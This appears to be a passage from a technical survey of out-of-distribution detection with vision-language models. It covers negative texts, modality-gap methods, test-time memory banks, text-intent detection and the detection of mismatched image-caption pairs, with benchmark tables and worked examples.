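| WordNet | 25.40 | 14.04 |
| Part-of-Speech | 32.12 | 18.41 |
| Common-20K | 43.02 | 28.77 |

With Common-20K, NegLabel was hardly better than MCM, and InterNeg accepted twice as many OOD images as it did with WordNet. WordNet contains many names of plants and animals, which may help explain why NegLabel does so well on iNaturalist. WordNet might not help as much on a benchmark of industrial parts.

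Language models can also supply candidates. EOE, which Li and colleagues describe, asks one for classes that look like the known ones, whereas NegLabel searches for distant words. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, EOE's average FPR95 was worse than NegLabel's (30.09% against 25.40%), but it did better on Places. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative texts to object detection, also gets candidates from a language model but selects them by text-to-text similarity. Its stated rule uses each candidate's similarity to the *least* similar known class, so a synonym of one class could pass just because it is far from another.

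Any list of negative texts may contain words that fit known images. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats this as a sampling bias and proposes a correction, arguing that simple selection rules miss how words are related in meaning. A user can check for the problem by scoring some known images and seeing which negative texts they match best. The user also needs these images to set the threshold, because the score that 95% of ID inputs will exceed can't be determined from class names and negative texts alone.

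## The case for combining images and words, and for updating the reference set during use

Word-based and image-based scores tend to fail on different inputs. In Jia and Wang's tests with SigLIP 2, class names detected most kinds of OOD image better than stored images did, but stored images did better on textures. Combining the two scores can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, for both ID and OOD inputs, and the ID and OOD means are 2 apart. Either score alone has an FPR95 of 36%. Averaging the two lowers this to 12% if their errors are independent, but changes nothing if their errors are perfectly correlated.

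A fixed reference set, whether it holds words or images, is also limited to what the designer thought of beforehand. A detector in use receives real OOD inputs, and these often resemble one another. For example, a camera trap that photographs one unfamiliar species will probably photograph it again. A memory bank stores embeddings of suspicious test inputs so that the detector can compare later inputs with them.

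### Adding images to the class names

Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, suspected that the modality gap makes text-based detectors accept too many OOD images. An image may be close to a class name, they argue, merely because of where it lies in the space. To test this, they averaged the embeddings of each class's known images into an image prototype, a single vector that stands for the class. They then computed the MCM score twice, once with the class names and once with the image prototypes, and averaged the results:

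$$
S_{\text{MMP}}(u) = \tfrac12\bigl(S_{\text{MCM}}(u;\ \text{class names}) + S_{\text{MCM}}(u;\ \text{image prototypes})\bigr).
$$

With a hundred ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and no training, average FPR95 fell from 32.58% to 24.18% and AUROC rose from 94.48% to 95.79%.

This shows that images help, but it is weak evidence that the modality gap was the problem. The prototypes came from all the training images of the hundred classes, so the combined score was based on far more information than a score from class names alone, and it might have been better even without a gap. The comparison also omits image prototypes alone, which might have done as well as the average.

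The same work has better evidence on this question. SUPREME, the full method, trains extra components on 16 images per class to bring images and texts closer together. The table lists the length of the gap for each dataset's images alongside that dataset's FPR95, with ImageNet as ID data.

| Images | Gap, plain CLIP | Gap, SUPREME | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, SUPREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.868 | 0.614 | – | – |
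| iNaturalist | 0.984 | 0.716 | 30.91 | 5.91 |
| SUN | 0.925 | 0.900 | 37.59 | 15.85 |
| Places | 0.910 | 0.896 | 44.69 | 26.18 |
| Textures | 0.937 | 0.927 | 57.77 | 34.88 |

Under plain CLIP, iNaturalist had the largest gap and the fewest false acceptances. On SUN, FPR95 fell by almost 22 points even though the gap barely changed. The known images moved towards the texts while the SUN images stayed where they were, so the difference between their gaps grew from 0.06 to 0.29. A detector benefits from that difference whatever the size of the gap. On iNaturalist, however, the gaps for the known images and the iNaturalist images shrank by about the same amount and FPR95 still fell by 25 points, so the gap does not explain every improvement.

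### How SUPREME estimates the image bias

SUPREME replaces the fixed phrase around each class name with trainable vectors. To each of these it adds two things: a version of the input image's embedding, which a small network *m* converts to the size that the text encoder accepts, and a vector *b* that stands for what the known images have in common. Wang and colleagues call this common part the image domain bias. They draw *b* from a Gaussian with mean μ, which they train with the loss

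$$
\ell_{\text{bias}} = \|\mu - m(u)\|_1 + \|b - m(u)\|_1 ,
$$

where the subscript 1 means the sum of absolute differences. The random draws are meant to keep the method from fitting its 16 images per class too closely. Averaged over those draws, however, the second term is smallest when the Gaussian has no spread at all, so this loss finds the centre of the known images but does not learn how much they vary. At test time SUPREME uses only the centre, μ.

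Two linear maps then convert image embeddings to the text region and back. The final score averages four MCM scores, which compare the original and converted image embeddings with class names and with image prototypes. On ImageNet, SUPREME's average FPR95 was 20.70%, against 42.74% for MCM. It rose to 24.61% without the bias, and to 26.02% when the trained model was scored with class names alone. Most of the improvement over MCM therefore came from training and remained without the image prototypes. On the near-OOD datasets, SUPREME accepted 71.44% of OOD images, compared with 85.37% for MCM.

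### Combining the original model with an adapted one

Training on known images can also do harm, because the adapted model may learn shortcuts that OOD images happen to share. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, therefore keep the original CLIP alongside the adapted version. Their method, MM-Log, stores no images. It has two embeddings of each input, *z*₀ from the frozen image encoder and *z*ₐ from the adapted one, and two embeddings of each class name, *t*₀ and *t*ₐ. The score for a class adds up all four similarities:

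$$
S = z_0\cdot t_0 + z_0\cdot t_a + z_a\cdot t_0 + z_a\cdot t_a = (z_0+z_a)\cdot(t_0+t_a).
$$

An Energy score then combines the classes. An OOD image that wrongly fits the adapted model should keep a high score only if it also fits the frozen one.

The table gives the average FPR95 on the four usual ImageNet datasets for different choices of similarities.

| Similarities in the score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
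| Frozen image, frozen text | 42.63 |
| Adapted image, adapted text | 45.88 |
| Both of the above | 46.61 |
| Adapted pair, plus adapted image with frozen text | 41.77 |
| Adapted pair, plus frozen image with adapted text | 21.37 |
| All four | 18.53 |

Adding the two models' scores together made detection worse. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing the frozen image embedding with the adapted text, which suggests that CLIP's image encoder worked better unchanged, while its class descriptions needed adjusting. These results are tentative, because the result for all four similarities had a standard deviation of 4 points over three training runs. The row with only frozen embeddings also has a reported variation of 1.23 points, although nothing in it is trained.

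Tamang and colleagues support the design with a proof that *S* can be at most 4 cos(δ/2), where δ is the larger of the angle between *z*₀ and *z*ₐ and the angle between *t*₀ and *t*ₐ. Disagreement between the models therefore limits the score, but the bound is usually too high to matter. CLIP's image-to-text cosines are typically around 0.3 even for correct matches, so four of them add up to about 1.2, and the bound falls to 1.2 only when δ reaches 145°. The proof could explain the results only if adaptation raised the cosines a great deal. Tamang and colleagues say that whether OOD inputs cause more disagreement is an empirical question.

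### How a memory bank works

SUPREME and MM-Log are fixed once training ends. Detectors with a memory bank go on changing, usually in these steps:

1. Score the input with an ordinary detector, such as MCM.
2. If the score is extreme, add the input's embedding to the bank. If the bank is full, delete an entry to make room.
3. Compare later inputs with the bank as well as with the fixed reference set, and lower the score of any input that resembles the stored OOD inputs.

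Suppose an unfamiliar orchid and a known daisy both score 0.70 against the fixed reference set, so the detector cannot separate them. The bank already holds several orchids that scored lower. The new orchid's cosine similarity to those orchids is 0.85, and the daisy's is 0.55. Subtracting these values from 0.70 gives −0.15 for the orchid and 0.15 for the daisy.

AdaNeg (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) applied this idea to negative texts. A word chosen in advance may fit the OOD images only loosely, so AdaNeg uses the words to sort incoming test images and builds new negative prototypes from the images it stores. *Respecting Modality Gap* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final score adds AdaNeg's own score to NegLabel's. The words still decide how the images are grouped, so an OOD image that fits none of them well may be hard to place. The image bank is also large; *TTL* (Ye, Liao and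 colleagues, 2026) measured it at 215 MB, the size of about 110,000 embeddings of 512 numbers each.

### Keeping the most suspicious images

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, do without negative texts. In the basic version of their detector, the fixed part is a k-NN score, the cosine between the input and its k-th nearest stored ID image. The bank is a priority queue, a list that always holds the most OOD-like inputs seen so far. When it is full, a new input enters only if its k-NN score is lower than that of the least suspicious entry, which it replaces. The final score is

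$$
S(u) = \cos(u, a_{(k)}) - \cos(u, b_{(5)}) ,
$$

where *a*₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored ID embedding and *b*₍₅₎ the fifth nearest embedding in the bank. Using the fifth neighbour limits the damage from mistakes, since a single known image that enters the bank by accident cannot by itself lower the score of others like it.

In a test on 200 ImageNet classes, the improvement depended on using real test inputs rather than artificial outliers. Plain k-NN had a far-OOD FPR95 of 30.35%, and adding the queue of test inputs reduced it to 21.47%. A fixed bank of artificial outliers, made by cropping known images until a classifier was unsure of them, raised it to 37.09%.

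The benefit was much smaller for near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, far-OOD FPR95 fell from 53.65% to 24.74%, but near-OOD FPR95 fell only from 61.22% to 56.98%. On the full ImageNet, near-OOD FPR95 rose slightly, from 70.87% to 71.41%. When a stream contains near-OOD inputs, the lowest-scoring images include both known and unknown ones, so the bank collects both.

These tests used ordinary image classifiers. Yang and colleagues also added the bank to two CLIP-based detectors, with ImageNet as ID data:

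| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 |
| MCM with OODD | 2.22 | 21.49 | 44.76 | 30.69 |
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 |
| NegLabel with OODD | 0.85 | 12.94 | 30.68 | 30.67 |

The figures are FPR95, as percentages. The bank removed more than nine tenths of MCM's false acceptances on iNaturalist but none on Places, where AUROC fell from 89.77% to 87.10%. The main cause may be that Places shows scenes, and many ImageNet photographs contain similar scenes in the background or belong to classes such as "church" and "seashore". Known images then resemble the bank's entries too. MCM's weakness on Places cannot be the whole reason, because MCM was weaker still on Textures, where the bank helped a lot. The choice of entries also seems to matter, since the same bank improved results on Places when NegLabel chose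 them.

A bank can fail more widely when the first detector is poor. Ye and colleagues tested OODD on CLIP with CIFAR-100 as ID data, where MCM alone accepts 73.09% of OOD images. Adding the bank raised this to 74.24%.

### A separate bank for each class

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed in *DCAC* that OOD images that a model assigns to the same class look more like one another than like that class's real members. For example, a model might label various unfamiliar white flowers as "daisy", some confidently and some not. The uncertain ones are easy to identify as OOD, and a detector can then use their similarity to the confident ones to identify those too.

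DCAC therefore keeps a separate bank of up to 20 images for every known class. It stores an image if its class probabilities are spread out enough, as measured by their entropy. The entry threshold is the entropy that only 5% of known training images exceed. When a class's bank is full, the oldest entry goes. For each stored image, DCAC keeps the embedding *b*ₙ and the class probabilities *p*ₙ, with all but the 20 highest set to zero. It then reduces the model's raw score *s*_c for class *c*:

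$$
\hat s_c = s_c - \alpha\sum_{n} p_n(c)\,\cos(u, b_n).
$$

DCAC lowers an image's class scores most for the classes that similar, uncertain images were assigned to. It updates the bank before scoring the current image, so an image that has just entered the bank is also compared with itself, which lowers its scores a little more.

Adding DCAC to MCM on ImageNet cut average FPR95 from 42.63% to 24.25%. The reduction was modest on near-OOD inputs, from 79.50% to 75.34% on NINCO and from 89.90% to 83.40% on SSB-hard.

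### Learning words from the stream

OODD and DCAC store images, while TTL, the method of Ye and colleagues, uses the stream to create texts. For each known class, it copies the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and makes the words before the class name trainable. These copies become negative texts. Training may produce a phrase that no person would write but whose embedding fits the OOD images in the stream.

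The stream is unlabelled, so TTL estimates which images are OOD. It scores each image with MCM and splits the scores into two groups at the threshold that minimises the variation within them. Training then raises the similarity between the negative texts and the presumed OOD images, and lowers it for the presumed ID images. It weights each group in inverse proportion to its share of the images, so that many ID images don't outweigh a few OOD ones.

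Some images of known classes will be wrongly presumed OOD, so TTL splits the presumed OOD images again by how well they match the negative texts, and pushes the texts away from the images that match less well. It saves up to 2,048 of the learned text embeddings, preferring those least similar to any class name. To score an image, it takes the image's highest cosine similarity to any saved embedding and subtracts a small multiple of it from the image's MCM score.

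On ImageNet, learning the texts reduced average FPR95 from 42.77% to 30.56%. Saving them in a bank reduced it to 18.40%, the second split to 12.46%, and adding a bank of images in the style of OODD to 9.19%. OODD's image bank alone had an average FPR95 of 23.64% in the same comparison, so the images and the learned texts evidently detect different inputs.

### Moving the class prototypes

Hu and colleagues question the use of text embeddings as class prototypes at all. They show that the best prototypes for classifying a set of images are weighted sums of those images' embeddings. A text embedding *r* usually has a part that no such sum can produce. If *Pr* is the part that a sum can produce, then for any unit-length prototype *w* made from images,

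$$
\|r-w\|^2 = 2-2\,r\cdot w = 2-2\,Pr\cdot w \ \ge\ 2\,(1-\|Pr\|).
$$

If *Pr* has a length of 0.9, the text is at least 0.45 away from the best prototype, however one phrases it.

This objection to text prototypes is weaker than it looks, because the theorem shows that text and image prototypes can differ in position but not that the difference harms detection. In a 512-dimensional space, any 512 linearly independent image embeddings span the whole space, so *Pr* equals *r* and the bound is zero. If part of *r* does lie outside the span of the image embeddings, that part is orthogonal to all of them and contributes nothing to their similarity with the text.

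The method itself does not depend on the theorem. It starts with the embeddings of the class names and of NegLabel's negative texts, then moves them as test images arrive. An image with a high NegLabel score updates the known classes, one with a low score updates the negative prototypes, and the method ignores those in between. Working out the gradient gives the update for prototype *w*_y:

$$
w_y \leftarrow \text{normalise}\Bigl(w_y + \tfrac{\eta}{\kappa}\,(P_y-\pi_y)\,u\Bigr).
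$$

Here η is the step size, *P*_y is the probability of *y* according to the original text embeddings, and π_y is its probability according to the current prototypes, at a temperature κ. The prototype for *y* moves towards the image when *P*_y is larger than π_y. The prototypes start as the text embeddings, so if both probabilities used the same temperature, they would be equal and no prototype would ever move. If κ is the higher temperature, the best-matching prototype moves towards the image and weak matches move away, so the method mostly reinforces CLIP's initial prediction.

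This approach stores only the accumulated effect of test inputs on the prototypes, whereas a bank stores the individual inputs. With ImageNet as ID data, its average FPR95 was 12.79%, about six percentage points better than AdaNeg's.

### When early mistakes affect later inputs

The main objection to updating the reference set during use is that the detector learns from its own decisions. If huskies are a known class and it wrongly stores one as out-of-distribution, later huskies will look more out-of-distribution. If it stores those as well, the error grows. The result could then depend on which images came first.

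In several of these methods the error cannot grow in that way. OODD admits images by their k-NN score against the fixed reference set, DCAC by the entropy of the model's original prediction, and the method of Hu and colleagues by the NegLabel score. None of these scores depends on how earlier inputs changed the bank or the prototypes, so a husky admitted by mistake does not make it easier for the next one to be admitted, though it can still lower the next one's final score. TTL is more vulnerable to this error growth because its second split uses texts it has already learned. Ye and colleagues added that split because they expected the influence of misjudged known images to build up from batch to batch, and the split improved their results.

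Another reason early images can have more influence is that the step size may shrink over time. Hu and colleagues make the step size η proportional to 1/√*i* for the *i*-th image that updates a group of prototypes, so the first image moves them ten times as far as the hundredth, other things being equal. They prove that, whatever order the images arrive in, the total loss after *N* images exceeds that of the best fixed prototypes by at most a constant times √*N*, so the average excess per image shrinks towards zero. But the loss measures agreement with CLIP's own predictions, so prototypes can meet this bound and still reproduce CLIP's mistakes.

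All methods have little information at the start. Wu and colleagues tracked DCAC over its first ten batches, with Places as the OOD data, and found that AUROC was unstable at first but settled as testing continued. It was least stable when the bank started empty. Over the whole test, however, starting with an empty bank gave a better FPR95 (24.25%) than starting with cropped known images (25.76%) or with OOD images from another source (24.73%). Starting with 800 images from the OOD test data gave 21.53%, but a user would rarely have those images.

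### Changes in the stream over time

Researchers usually shuffle ID and OOD images together before a test. Wu and colleagues did this with five random seeds, which guards against a result that depends on one favourable order. It does not test a stream whose mix of ID and OOD images changes over time, since every shuffled stream has roughly the same mix throughout.

Yang and colleagues tested such a change by running OODD on three OOD datasets one after another, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and an ordinary classifier instead of CLIP. They used three orders, so each dataset came first, second and third once. The table rearranges their FPR95 figures by each dataset's position.

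| OOD dataset | No bank | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 53.56 | 35.33 | 42.40 | 45.42 |
| Places365 | 60.70 | 50.60 | 53.61 | 58.63 |
| House numbers | 51.75 | 8.12 | 17.76 | 18.68 |

The bank helped in every position despite its old entries, but the benefit shrank over time. For Places365, it was about ten points when the dataset came first and two when it came last. A priority queue keeps its most extreme entries indefinitely, which leaves less room for a new kind of OOD input with less extreme scores.

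DCAC deletes the oldest entry instead. With ImageNet as ID data and four OOD datasets in succession, Wu and colleagues found that this adapted better than replacing the entry with the highest or lowest entropy. Separate banks for each class also worked better than one shared bank of 20,000 entries. They suggest that a long run of landscapes fills a shared bank with entries that are no use when photographs of plants and animals follow, whereas a limit of 20 entries per class leaves space in the other classes' banks.

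For TTL's bank of texts, keeping the texts least similar to the class names worked better than deleting the oldest, with an FPR95 of 12.46% against 14.69% on ImageNet. Saving every text was much worse, at 23.19%. Keeping recent entries is probably the better choice if the stream will change, and keeping those least similar to the class names if it will stay stable, but the designer has to guess which will happen.

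As the bank fills, the scores of known images will fall, so a detector whose threshold was set with an empty bank will reject more than the intended 5% of them. A tester who computes AUROC and FPR95 from the whole stream afterwards will not see this increase in rejections. The detector may also accept a photograph and later reject it, so anyone who has to justify a rejection needs a record of what the bank held at the time.

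### When OOD inputs are rare

Banks work best when the stream contains many OOD inputs. DCAC's entropy threshold is set so that about 5% of known images exceed it and qualify for storage, if they resemble the training images. In a stream of 10,000 known images and 100 OOD images, about 500 known images would therefore qualify, but at most 100 OOD images would. With 10,000 OOD images instead, the same 500 known images could be a small minority of those that qualify.

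Yang and colleagues tested this ratio with 10,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes and 100 from OpenImage-O, in five random orders. When the bank started empty, AUROC fluctuated over the first few batches, but it settled at a similar level however the bank was initially filled. Only about 51 OOD images would have arrived after ten batches of 512 images, and their usual queue for this dataset holds 2,048, so nearly all its entries must have been known images or artificial outliers. The experiment compared ways of filling the bank at the start, so it shows that detection stabilises in such a stream but doesn't measure how much the bank improves detection.

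Their other results suggest that the improvement would be smaller. Performance declined when they made the queue too large, because known images accumulated in it. Their theorem in favour of the bank also assumes that at least some minimum share of its entries are real OOD inputs. The best queue size therefore depends on how many OOD inputs will arrive. If a factory camera records one defect in ten thousand products, even a small bank may never fill with useful examples.

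TTL guesses labels by splitting scores into two groups, so it will find two groups in any batch, even one that contains only known images. Weighting by group size then gives the smaller, mislabelled group as much influence as the rest. Ye and colleagues found TTL robust to batch sizes from 8 to 512, but changing the batch size doesn't change how rare OOD images are.

### What each method knows that a fixed reference set does not

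These detectors all use the same CLIP model and the same four OOD datasets for ImageNet, and the papers' figures for plain MCM differ by less than 0.2 points, so their results are roughly comparable. However, the detectors use different information. The last column gives average FPR95.

| Detector | Known images | Words beyond the class names | Test inputs | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | No | No | 42.77 |
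| SUPREME | 16 per class | No | No | 20.70 |
| MM-Log | A few per class | No | No | 18.53 |
| MCM with OODD | Optional, to start the bank | No | Yes | 24.79 |
| MCM with DCAC | To set the entry threshold | No | Yes | 24.25 |
| AdaNeg | None | Yes | Yes | 19.22 |
| Hu and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | 12.79 |
| TTL | None | No | Yes | 12.46 |

Every method needs known images to set its final threshold. TTL's advantage over SUPREME is therefore not evidence that text is a better reference than images, because TTL has learned from the OOD data and SUPREME has not. A fairer comparison is with OODD and AdaNeg, which learn from the same stream, and TTL clearly beats both. TTL is slower than OODD and MCM, taking 11.40 milliseconds per image against 8.23 for OODD and 8.18 for MCM.

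TTL needs to learn only briefly. When Ye and colleagues stopped updating the texts after 1,280 test images, FPR95 was still 14.21% and the time per image fell to 8.36 milliseconds. A user could collect a modest sample where the detector will run, use it to update the reference set once, and then keep the set fixed. That would avoid most of the problems caused by shifting thresholds, if later OOD inputs resemble the early ones.

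Each benchmark test usually draws its OOD images from a single dataset. This makes the task easier for any method that learns from the stream, because it only has to find what distinguishes one dataset from another. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, TTL reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 73.09% to 2.36%. CIFAR-100 photographs are very small and become blurry when enlarged for CLIP, so the learned texts may partly describe image sharpness. A stream in which every OOD image came from a different source would show how much of the improvement comes from recognising new classes.

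## Detecting unusual texts and mismatched image-text pairs

The detectors described so far take an image as input and use texts only for comparison, as does the pipeline in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025). But a customer-service assistant receives sentences, and a company that collects training data receives images with captions. In these settings, a text can be unusual in itself, or an ordinary caption can be paired with the wrong image.

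### Comparing a text with stored texts

For text, the reference set holds embeddings of known examples, such as several thousand requests that a banking assistant can handle. A new request with a large k-NN distance counts as OOD. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to robots, comparing embeddings of new observations with prior experience.

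In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model trained on general prose to fill in missing words, to sort requests to dialogue systems into known intents. They then scored new requests by Mahalanobis distance to the closest intent. They compared this with using the classifier's highest class probability and with a simpler convolutional network. The table gives FPR95 as a percentage, averaged over ten runs.

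| Requests | RoBERTa, class probability | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | Convolutional, class probability | Convolutional, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (150 intents) | 12.5 | 7.3 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| ROSTD (12 intents) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 32.5 | 7.8 |
| SNIPS (7 intents, some held out) | 18.2 | 11.2 | 20.2 | 37.8 |

Distance scores detected unusual texts better than class probabilities on all three datasets with RoBERTa, but only on ROSTD with the convolutional network, so their advantage depends on the encoder.

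This comparison doesn't include a k-NN score, though the fine-tuned embeddings look suitable for one. On CLINC150, a request's similarity to the mean of its own intent averaged 0.96, while the means of different intents had an average similarity of 0. If these are cosine similarities, a request scaled to length 1 is about 0.28 from its own intent's mean and 1.41 from another's, with the means scaled the same way. A request's nearest neighbours should therefore nearly always share its intent. Only a direct test would show where OOD requests fall.

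### Topic, wording and length

Most of the errors that Podolskiy and colleagues describe involved closely related topics. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message aloud. It also matched a question about an actress's age to the intent for asking how old the assistant is. On SNIPS, results varied widely depending on which intents were held out, because some splits held out one intent and kept a closely related one.

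Some errors on ROSTD arose because known requests in the test set used different words from those in training, so a reference set should hold several phrasings of each request. Differences in wording between known and OOD requests can also make a benchmark too easy. ROSTD's OOD requests are mostly subjective, vague or emotional. When its known requests were grouped into three broad classes, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 98.0%. RoBERTa's 99.8% on the same data is therefore weak evidence that distance captures meaning.

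A text's length affects its distance from its neighbours. Suppose a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors. Changing one word in a five-word request moves the embedding by a fifth of the difference between the two word vectors. In a fifty-word message, the same change moves the embedding by a fiftieth of that difference, so one strange instruction in a long, ordinary message barely changes the distance. Averages of fewer words also vary more, so a harmless short request can lie far from its neighbours. Modern encoders read words in context and don't follow this arithmetic exactly. A designer can check for length effects by plotting the distances of known texts against their length, and can score long texts sentence by sentence.

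### Text encoders trained on captions

CLIP's text encoder was trained to match captions with images, and that training did little to preserve meaning that a picture doesn't show. "Activate my card" and "cancel my card" could caption the same photograph, so CLIP may place them close together even though a bank must treat them differently. The encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't take in most long documents unless the user splits them.

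An encoder trained on general prose has to use grammar, tone and topic to predict missing words, so it should keep more information about them than CLIP's text encoder does. But that training doesn't group texts by intent, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning on known requests consistently improved detection. They didn't test CLIP's text encoder, so how much the two kinds of encoder differ is still a guess.

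### Three tests for an image with its text

A pair gives the detector three distances to check:

- **Image test:** the k-NN distance from the image to stored images.
- **Text test:** the k-NN distance from the text to stored texts.
- **Pairing test:** the distance from the image to its own text.

The pairing test needs some correct pairs to set its threshold, but no nearest-neighbour search. This threshold has to be much higher than the other two because the modality gap keeps even a correct caption far from its image.

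In the following invented example, the reference set contains photographs of dogs and cats with their captions. All distances are 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Pair | Image test | Text test | Pairing test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo, "a dog" | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.310 |
| Dog photo, "a cat" | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.337 |
| Husky photo, "a husky pulling a sledge" | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.357 |
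| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | |

The dog photo with the caption "a cat" passes the image and text tests because the reference set contains many dog photos and many captions about cats. It fails only the pairing test. The husky pair is correct and passes all three tests, but its image and caption are both slightly unusual, so its average distance is higher than that of the mismatched pair. Any threshold on the average that accepts the husky pair also accepts the mismatched one.

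### Why an average can hide a mismatch

Leaving out the pairing test makes a mismatch impossible to detect by adding distances. Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, prove this for any score that is the sum of an image-only part *a* and a text-only part *b*. Take two correct pairs, (*u*₁, *v*₁) and (*u*₂, *v*₂), and swap their texts. The totals are the same:

$$
[a(u_1)+b(v_2)]+[a(u_2)+b(v_1)] = [a(u_1)+b(v_1)]+[a(u_2)+b(v_2)] .
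$$

The swapped pairs are no further away on average than the correct ones, whatever the encoder, the reference set or the value of k.

Adding the pairing distance breaks this equality. When correct pairs are compared with swapped pairs, the image and text terms still cancel, leaving the pairing term. But a deployed detector scores one pair at a time against a fixed threshold, so the image and text terms don't cancel, and their ordinary variation obscures the pairing distance.

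Putting all three distances on the same scale does not solve this. Suppose the distances are independent and Gaussian, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct ID pairs. A mismatch raises the pairing distance by 3, while a matched pair from a new domain has image and text distances that are each higher by 2. Every rule in the table rejects 5% of correct ID pairs, and the figures show the share of OOD pairs each rule accepts.

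| Rule | Mismatched pair | Matched pair from a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the average | 47% | 25% |
| Flag if any test fails | 18% | 30% |
| Pairing test alone | 9% | 95% |

Flagging a pair if it fails any of three tests makes detection of new domains slightly worse but detection of mismatched pairs much better. Each test can then reject only about 1.7% of ID pairs, because three tests that each rejected 5% would together reject 14%.

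### Joining the two vectors

A detector can instead join the image and text embeddings into one long vector and search for neighbours among stored pairs. If both parts have length 1, half the squared distance between two joined vectors is

$$
\tfrac12\|(u,v)-(u',v')\|^2 = (1-u\cdot u')+(1-v\cdot v') ,
$$

which is the image distance plus the text distance. Separate tests can find the nearest image in one stored pair and the nearest text in another. Here both must come from the same pair, so the joined distance can reveal a mismatch without comparing the image with its own text.

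In the invented example, suppose that "a cat" is 0.12 from the nearest caption of a dog, and the dog photo is 0.35 from the nearest photo of a cat. The joined distance of the mismatched pair is then about 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27 to a dog pair and 0.35 + 0.08 = 0.43 to a cat pair. The smaller distance, 0.27, is only slightly above the correct dog pair's 0.23 and well below the husky's distance of at least 0.38. Joining the vectors also fails to detect this mismatch. It would work better if captions about dogs and cats were further apart, or if known pairs varied less.

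### Experiments with mismatched pairs

Duong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *General-Purpose Multi-Modal OOD Detection Framework*, compared joined embeddings with image-text similarity. Their OOD pairs had swapped texts, came from a new dataset, or had noise added to the image. They fine-tuned CLIP and trained a small classifier on the joined embeddings, using labels for 1% of each kind of OOD pair. With bird photographs as ID data, the detectors caught the following percentages of OOD pairs.

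| Kind of OOD pair | Classifier on joined vectors | Image-text similarity | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped texts | 7.3 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Birds from another dataset | 99.5 | 20.0 | 97.8 |
| Noisy images | 100 | 99.9 | 98.7 |

The threshold was meant to reject about 5% of ID pairs, so a detector with no useful information would also catch about 5% of OOD pairs. On swapped texts, the classifier was barely better than that, catching 9.6% for chest X-rays and 5.1% for everyday photographs from COCO. Similarity caught 63.1% of swapped texts for the X-rays and 98.4% for COCO, where swapped captions usually mention different objects.

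The combined detector multiplies two probabilities that a pair is ID, one from the classifier and one from the similarity. If a mismatched pair gets 0.98 from the classifier and 0.10 from the similarity, the average is 0.54 but the product is about 0.10. A doubtful but correct pair with 0.5 from both has an average of 0.50 and a product of 0.25, so only multiplying ranks it above the mismatched pair.

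Multiplying by image-text similarity can also make detection worse. In *'No' Matters*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2024) used photographs and long dialogues about them, with animals as the unknown class. They averaged an image score and a dialogue score from classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings, then multiplied the average by the image-dialogue similarity. About 10,000 of the 37,000 OOD pairs were mismatched. Averaged over several ways of computing the scores from each class's highest value, this combined score had an FPR95 of 58.8%, against 62.1% for images alone and 69.8% for dialogues alone. When Gao and colleagues removed the mismatched pairs, FPR95 was 58.1% with the similarity factor and 48.5% without it. An animal photograph with a dialogue about that animal is a good match, so similarity gives no reason to reject it and mostly adds noise.

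With the Mahalanobis distance, the best scoring method, the full combination did not lower FPR95 even when the test included mismatched pairs. FPR95 was 49.7%, compared with 49.2% for images alone, though AUROC improved slightly, from 81.3% to 83.2%.

These experiments support keeping a separate pairing test, but both use classifiers trained for the task rather than k-NN distances, so they are only indirect evidence for the three-test design with nearest neighbours. Research on pairs also needs real captions, because texts built from class names can't reproduce the mistakes people make when they describe a picture. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its data as image-text pairs but uses such texts when images have no captions.

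### Checking a caption against the neighbours' captions

*LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) uses nearest neighbours to find mismatched image-text pairs. It finds the stored images closest to the new image and measures the average distance from their captions to the new caption. It also finds the stored captions closest to the new caption and measures the average distance from their images to the new image. The final score is a weighted sum of these two averages and the distance between the new image and its own caption. Distant neighbours count for less in the averages. Because the stored pairs may contain errors too, neighbours also count for less if their own image and caption fit poorly.

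If a photo of a dog has the caption "a cat", the images nearest to it have captions about dogs, and the captions nearest to "a cat" belong to photos of cats. Either comparison can reveal the error, even though the photo and the caption each have close neighbours.

The main tests replaced 40% of the captions with captions from other items that shared a category or a noun. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. The tuned weights come from a validation set with known errors.

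| Data | Pairing distance | Neighbours only | All, fixed weights | All, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k photographs | 94.8 | 83.2 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| COCO photographs | 93.8 | 86.1 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Film posters and plots | 85.1 | 67.5 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 64.1 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 70.4 |

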